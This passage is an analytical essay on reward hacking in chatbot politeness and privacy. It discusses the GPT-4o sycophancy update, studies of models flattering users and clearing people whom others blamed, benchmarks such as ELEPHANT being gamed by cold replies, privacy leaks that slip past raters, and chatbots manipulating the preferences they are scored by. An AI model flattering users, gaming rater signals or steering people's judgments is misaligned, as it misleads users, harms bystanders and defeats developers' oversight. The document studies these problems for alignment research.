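In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

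One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the clicks.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company sided with the users and later said this had been the wrong call.

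The panel gap explains this better than the prediction gap does, since real users did like the replies. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging a reply written for them, often about themselves, and they don't represent everyone whose norms a reply might break. They also weren't chosen to apply OpenAI's standard, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. If that document set the standard, the users were the wrong panel even if they perfectly represented the public.

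The conditions gap may also have contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This assumes that the same users would have judged the replies differently later. That is plausible, but neither account gives evidence that people who had clicked thumbs-up changed their minds.

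OpenAI also wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. In Coyne's terms, it was treating the clicks as evidence, not as an exercise of authority. If the users had been a panel with authority over the chatbot's manner, OpenAI would have needed a reason beyond disliking the result to overrule them.

### A Reddit forum as the measure of flattery

To say that a model flatters people too much, researchers need to know how much would be right. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from the sociology of politeness, in which a person's "face" is the self-image they want to keep up in front of others. We protect other people's face by approving of what they do and by not imposing on them. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's face to excess, though politeness normally requires some of this protection.

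One study used people's replies as a baseline. On 3,027 requests for advice, models offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of replies and people in 22 per cent. Models used indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions, in 87 per cent of replies and people in 20 per cent. Many of the human replies came from Reddit, where strangers can be blunt, so the difference may be partly because the people were less polite than most of us would want.

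For moral judgments, the researchers used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used the top comment as a stand-in for ground truth. In one example, someone who found no bins in a park left their rubbish hanging from a tree. The forum blamed them, but GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

When models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared an average of 44 per cent of the people the forum had blamed and blamed 25 per cent of those it had cleared. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash looked the least sycophantic because it cleared only 18 per cent of those the forum had blamed. But it also blamed 47 per cent of those the forum had cleared, so it may have been harsher rather than more honest. Cheng and colleagues describe the forum as an imperfect proxy that may reflect its users' particular viewpoint.

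Measures of flattery can also be hacked. *FIGS* (2026) criticises one such measure, ELEPHANT, because warmth raises a reply's sycophancy score. In its experiment, a model wrote replies that minimised three of ELEPHANT's scores. These cold replies passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave suitable validation. A developer who trained a chatbot to do well on ELEPHANT could make it merely unfriendly.

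*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard. It reports that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When the Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Those who got a sycophantic reply about a conflict became 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were right, depending on the experiment, and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they preferred and trusted the sycophantic model. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covers two of the experiments, reports that people rated the sycophantic model's replies 9 per cent higher for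 quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

This is good evidence that being told you are right changes what you intend to do, and that people like hearing it. It is weaker evidence about flattery, at least in the experiment where people discussed conflicts from their own lives. No forum had judged those conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. They instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. Some participants had probably behaved quite well, so the second chatbot was unfair to them and may have deserved part of its lower rating.

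There is also some evidence that raters reward flattery, but mostly in tone. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for advice in three datasets of the kind developers train on. The replies people preferred contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the ones they rejected, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest ways of coping instead of real changes. Raters in these datasets seem to have rewarded politeness more than agreement.

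### When the user is pleased and bystanders are not

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they refused to visit their sick brother, and the chatbot replies, "You did what was right for you." The user is pleased, but the brother would be hurt, and people on a Reddit forum would call the user selfish. Whether the chatbot hacked its training signal seems to depend on whose verdict we choose as the standard.

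I think part of the trouble is that the verdicts answer different questions. Whether the reply treats the user considerately is mostly for the user to judge, perhaps with help from others who share the user's norms. Whether the user wronged the brother is a moral question about two people, and the user's satisfaction with the answer can't settle it. A reply can be polite and still give bad advice. Coyne's main recommendation to developers, which would help here, is to split what raters judge into separate dimensions and decide what role their verdicts should have for each one. A developer could then use users' ratings to train a chatbot's tone but not its moral judgments about their conflicts with other people.

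The bystanders' verdict shouldn't automatically be final either. It is useful because they have nothing to gain from the answer, but it has its own conditions gap and panel gap. Forum members read only the poster's account, not the brother's, and they are strangers who may expect more or less of families than this family does.

The sycophantic chatbot may fail even by the user's own standard. According to the preprint, participants who used it called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other participants did theirs. People who want an honest opinion, and think they have received one, are approving something they didn't get. If they would withdraw their approval after learning that the chatbot sides with everybody, their thumbs-up falls in the conditions gap. This doesn't apply to users who knowingly wanted only comfort.

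### A reply that merely seems polite

Arguably, a reply that seems polite *is* polite, so a model can't fake politeness the way it can fake a correct program. This is partly right, since courtesy doesn't require warm feelings. A bored waiter who treats a customer well has been polite, and a chatbot's "How can I help?" is still polite even though it greets everyone that way.

A reply that seems polite is polite only if it seems so to the right people under proper conditions. An apology that blames the user seems polite only to someone in a hurry, and a chummy refusal only to a panel of young raters. Developers can't observe how a reply would seem to the right people under those conditions. They observe clicks and ratings, and a reply that scores well on those measures may not be polite.

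Privacy leaves much more room for hacking. Suppose a chatbot writes a summary for a user's employer and leaves in a patient's date of birth, postcode and sex. No rater notices, but the employer can work out who the patient is. Careful reading would usually expose a hidden insult, but it might not help the raters here, because they would also need to know what other records the employer holds.

Training on raters' verdicts could make this worse by removing the leaks that raters notice and leaving mostly those they miss. Suppose a model produces 50 obvious leaks and 50 subtle ones, raters catch 90 per cent of the obvious leaks and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often raters catch it. Five obvious leaks and 45 subtle ones would remain. The number that raters catch would fall by 82 per cent, from 50 to 9, while the true number would fall by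 only half.

### What each view can call hacking

The views differ most over replies that people like.

| Who or what sets the standard | What counts as hacking | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Facts independent of judgment | Winning approval without meeting the standard, even if everyone approves | Meeting the standard, whatever people think |
| The community | Winning approval that its members would withdraw under proper conditions | Pleasing them under those conditions |
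| The panel | Scoring well on replies the panel would reject, or approved only by mistake | Pleasing a well-informed panel, even if the public objects |
| The developer | Breaking the instructions, even if users are delighted | Following them as the developer meant them, even if users are offended |
| Each rater | Exploiting a person's haste or ignorance | Pleasing that person on reflection, whoever else objects |

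The refusal with "thank you" in every sentence can count as hacking on all five views, provided that raters dislike it and, if the developer sets the standard, that the instructions ask for ordinary courtesy. The GPT-4o update is judged differently depending on the view. If the developer sets the standard, the update was a clear case of hacking, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. If each user has their own standard, it was hacking only for users who would have changed their minds after thinking about it. If the users in OpenAI's test were a panel with authority and understood what they were approving, the update succeeded and OpenAI overruled them.

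That result counts against giving any group of satisfied users so much authority. Coyne limits a panel's authority by requiring its view of harmfulness to be a reasonable view of *harmfulness* and not of something else. If a panel approved of replies that fuelled users' anger because the replies were fun to read, it would arguably no longer be judging whether they were harmful. But someone has to decide when this has happened, and the panel can't be the only judge.

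The community view gives the most plausible account of hacked politeness. It explains what is wrong with the mocking apology and the chummy refusal without supposing that a whole attentive community could be mistaken about its own manners. But it gives us no grounds to condemn a reply that such a community accepts, even if the community accepts it only because chatbots have changed what people mind. For privacy, the view explains why the leak to the employer is wrong, since people would object if they knew what the employer could work out. The clinic that sells diagnoses with its patients' acceptance is a harder case. A model trained to copy that clinic's practice would match the community's verdict exactly, so we could call it hacking only by appealing to something else, such as the harm to patients.

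## What follows when an AI system changes the judgments behind its standard

Suppose chatbots answer curtly for ten years and people get used to it. At the start, 60 per cent of a community finds "As I said, the answer is no" rude, and by the end only 20 per cent does. A representative panel with plenty of time now calls the reply polite, and the reward model predicts this correctly, so the chatbot meets its standard without changing its replies.

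This is different from misleading raters. A rater who misses the insult in an apology will withdraw their approval on a second reading, but people who have stopped minding curtness won't mind the reply however often they reread it. On the community view, the reply is no longer rude. Similarly, a party that wins an election by changing voters' minds really has won, though we can still ask whether it changed their minds fairly.

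### Which version of a person to satisfy

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary training assumes a person scores a system's behaviour by one fixed rule. In their model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system can change. The same person may score the same action differently at different times, so someone has to decide which scores count.

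In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step earns these totals:

| Whose scores count | One step | Five steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −500 | Never show them |
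| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | −100 + (4 × 100) = 300 | Show them if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 500 | Always show them |

Most of us would trust the Bob of the first row, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a user might hate being told that his favourite joke demeans people, and later be glad that somebody told him.

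Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the last row because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This is a stronger reason to worry about flattery and persuasion than to think that training rewards a model for changing a whole community's manners, since a single reply can hardly do that. Even without such a reward, manners could shift as people spend years talking to a model, and the standard could drift if the developer then trains the next model on their judgments.

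### Evidence that chatbots change people

The best evidence concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed unscripted speech from 737,083 hours of podcasts. They estimated how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT, based on other words that had followed similar trends before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more often than estimated.

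They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent.

Use of "delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the estimate, around the time people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. People might turn against chatbot manners in the same way, although other words ChatGPT favours, such as "meticulous", have stayed more common.

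Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar rise in AI-associated words in 22.1 million words of unscripted podcast speech, but no consistent change in synonyms of those words. Anderson et al. leave open whether AI caused the rise. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback leads models to overuse such words. If so, some raters' preferences may already have influenced other people's speech through a model.

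People have also become less polite to chatbots. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a "please", a thank-you or another marker of politeness fell from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent. All the prompts came from conversations users chose to share. Many more people were also using ChatGPT by 2025, so the share may have fallen because the newer users were blunter. And someone who stops saying "please" to software may still expect it from a colleague.

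Chatbots can also change moral judgments, at least when they are instructed to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts rated below 5. Ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had given ratings low enough to raise. Participants also discussed other acts with a neutral chatbot, and those ratings barely changed.

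The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so their averages would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, changing people's private judgments doesn't change a norm unless they also come to expect something different of one another.

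The study that comes closest to showing a change in a norm is about privacy. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, participants agreed more, by an average of 0.74 points, that it is acceptable for people in general, not just themselves, to share intimate information with AI systems. But every participant used a chatbot, so we don't know how much the answers would have changed without one. About a tenth of those who started also dropped out, and they may have been less comfortable confiding in software. The result also doesn't show that participants would accept a chatbot passing on what they share, such as telling an employer about a divorce.

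These studies show changes in how people talk and in some of their moral judgments, along with tentative evidence of a change in one privacy norm, which concerns AI itself. None of them shows that AI has changed what people find rude or offensive in one another. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use a curt chatbot, a courteous one or none for several months, then ask them to judge messages between people and say which ones they would expect others to mind.

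### A right that depends on expectations

American courts have worried about a similar problem for decades. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), surveillance has counted as a search if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under this test, anyone who changes how much privacy people reasonably expect also changes what the amendment protects.

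In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that its agents could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said that such "conditioned" expectations could not determine how far the right extends, and that "a normative inquiry would be proper", meaning that judges would have to ask what people *ought* to be able to expect.

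Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and widely reported. The researchers surveyed American adults two weeks before the ruling and then one week, one year and two years after it, with between 700 and 1,399 people in each survey. They asked whether someone under arrest would reasonably expect the police to carry out various searches, and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for a greater expectation of privacy.

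For phones, the average rose from 2.79 before the ruling to 3.00 a week later. It was 2.74 after a year and 2.78 after two years. Only the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the ruling had changed their expectations. Expectations about physical searches, such as car searches, did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that one court ruling, even a famous one, doesn't change expectations for long, but it is less reassuring about chatbots. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and they might respond differently to losing some. Kugler and Strahilevitz also can't rule out that people slowly get used to a new practice after seeing it for years. They doubt that this happens much with police searches, because most people never see one. It may be more likely with chatbots, because people see what chatbots do every day.

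Some expectations of privacy did fall during the study. When asked whether police would violate reasonable expectations by remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, people averaged 4.03 before *Riley* and 3.75 two years later. The ruling can't easily explain this fall, and the surveys don't show its cause, but the fall suggests that such expectations can decline without any announcement.

### Fixing the standard at a date

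A developer could protect its standard by fixing it at a date, for example by using only verdicts that people gave before chatbots became common. The chatbot could then gain nothing by changing what people object to. Philosophers who tie offensiveness to the reactions of present-day people fix their standard in a similar way.

But norms also change for good reasons. If the people a word refers to come to find it demeaning, a chatbot with a fixed standard would go on using it and might help keep it in circulation. Carroll and colleagues use Bob to show how a fixed standard could prevent change. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he ever stops being one.

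Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this cost mathematically. In their model, people gradually adapt their values to changing conditions, while each person's AI assistant pulls them back towards the values it has learned from their past. If conditions change at a steady speed, people end up this many steps behind:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

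Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the paper's usual settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates a tenth as fast, the lag grows to 220 steps. The lag grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and fixing the standard at a date amounts to setting λ to zero.

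The formula describes simulated people, not real ones, and assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best, regardless of which values people accept. This assumption is plausible for privacy, since norms from before databases were easy to combine may fail to protect people now. It is less plausible for politeness. If a community's expectations determine what is polite, there may be no separate standard for those expectations to lag behind.

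### Counting only changes that AI didn't cause

A less rigid rule would let the standard change only as it would have without the AI system. Carroll and colleagues call one version of this rule "natural shifts". It scores a system by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing.

It would be very hard to find out what those preferences are. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and even people who never use a chatbot deal with people who do. A developer could try the method Yakura and colleagues used for words, and use norms that chatbots are unlikely to affect to predict the course of another norm. That would require years of survey data from before chatbots existed, and some confidence that a change in one norm of politeness doesn't affect the others.

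Even with a perfect estimate of the AI's influence, the rule would sort changes in judgment by their cause, which is a poor guide to whether they are good. Suppose a chatbot explains to someone why a joke hurts the people it is about, and an advertising campaign persuades someone else that the joke is harmless. The rule would discard the first change and keep the second.

Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied with the result as if the system had done nothing. Bob's original self would veto the conspiracy theories. This rule would allow changes in norms that both older and younger generations can accept, such as men keeping their hats on indoors. But it would also give a veto to people who were content to use a slur, and so block some of the changes we have most reason to want.

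### Asking people again

The remaining option is for a developer to survey a representative panel every year, publish the results with their dates, and say where its own products may have contributed to a change. The standard could still change, but people would be able to see when it did.

Surveying people again doesn't undo a system's influence on them because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a person whose preferences a system has changed will sincerely report the new ones. We also can't count on people to notice the influence. In the study by Teng and colleagues, participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

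Telling people about the influence can also change their answers. At the end of their surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told everyone about the *Riley* ruling and asked the questions about phones again. Among people who hadn't already heard of it, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, a much bigger effect than the ruling itself had produced. A developer should therefore ask people its questions before and after telling them how its chatbot may have influenced them.

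The developer should also avoid showing AI verdicts to the panel. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall pattern of labels, and the model scored better when the researchers tested it against those labels. The task did not involve manners and nobody's norms had changed, but a developer who surveyed people this way could easily mistake the model's output for public opinion.

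With these precautions, asking again works fairly well for politeness. If people know how chatbots may have changed their manners and still don't mind a curt reply, it is hard to see what could make the reply rude. The developer may have behaved badly, for instance if it made its chatbot curt to save money and waited for everyone to get used to it. But that is a complaint about how the developer treated people, and it would be just as strong if they had become more courteous.

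Privacy is a harder case. Suppose a survey finds that people now accept AI assistants passing their diagnoses to employers. These disclosures would still harm patients, just as the clinic's sale of diagnoses did. As the Supreme Court recognized in *Smith*, someone then has to decide what people should be able to expect, and another survey of what they do expect won't settle that.
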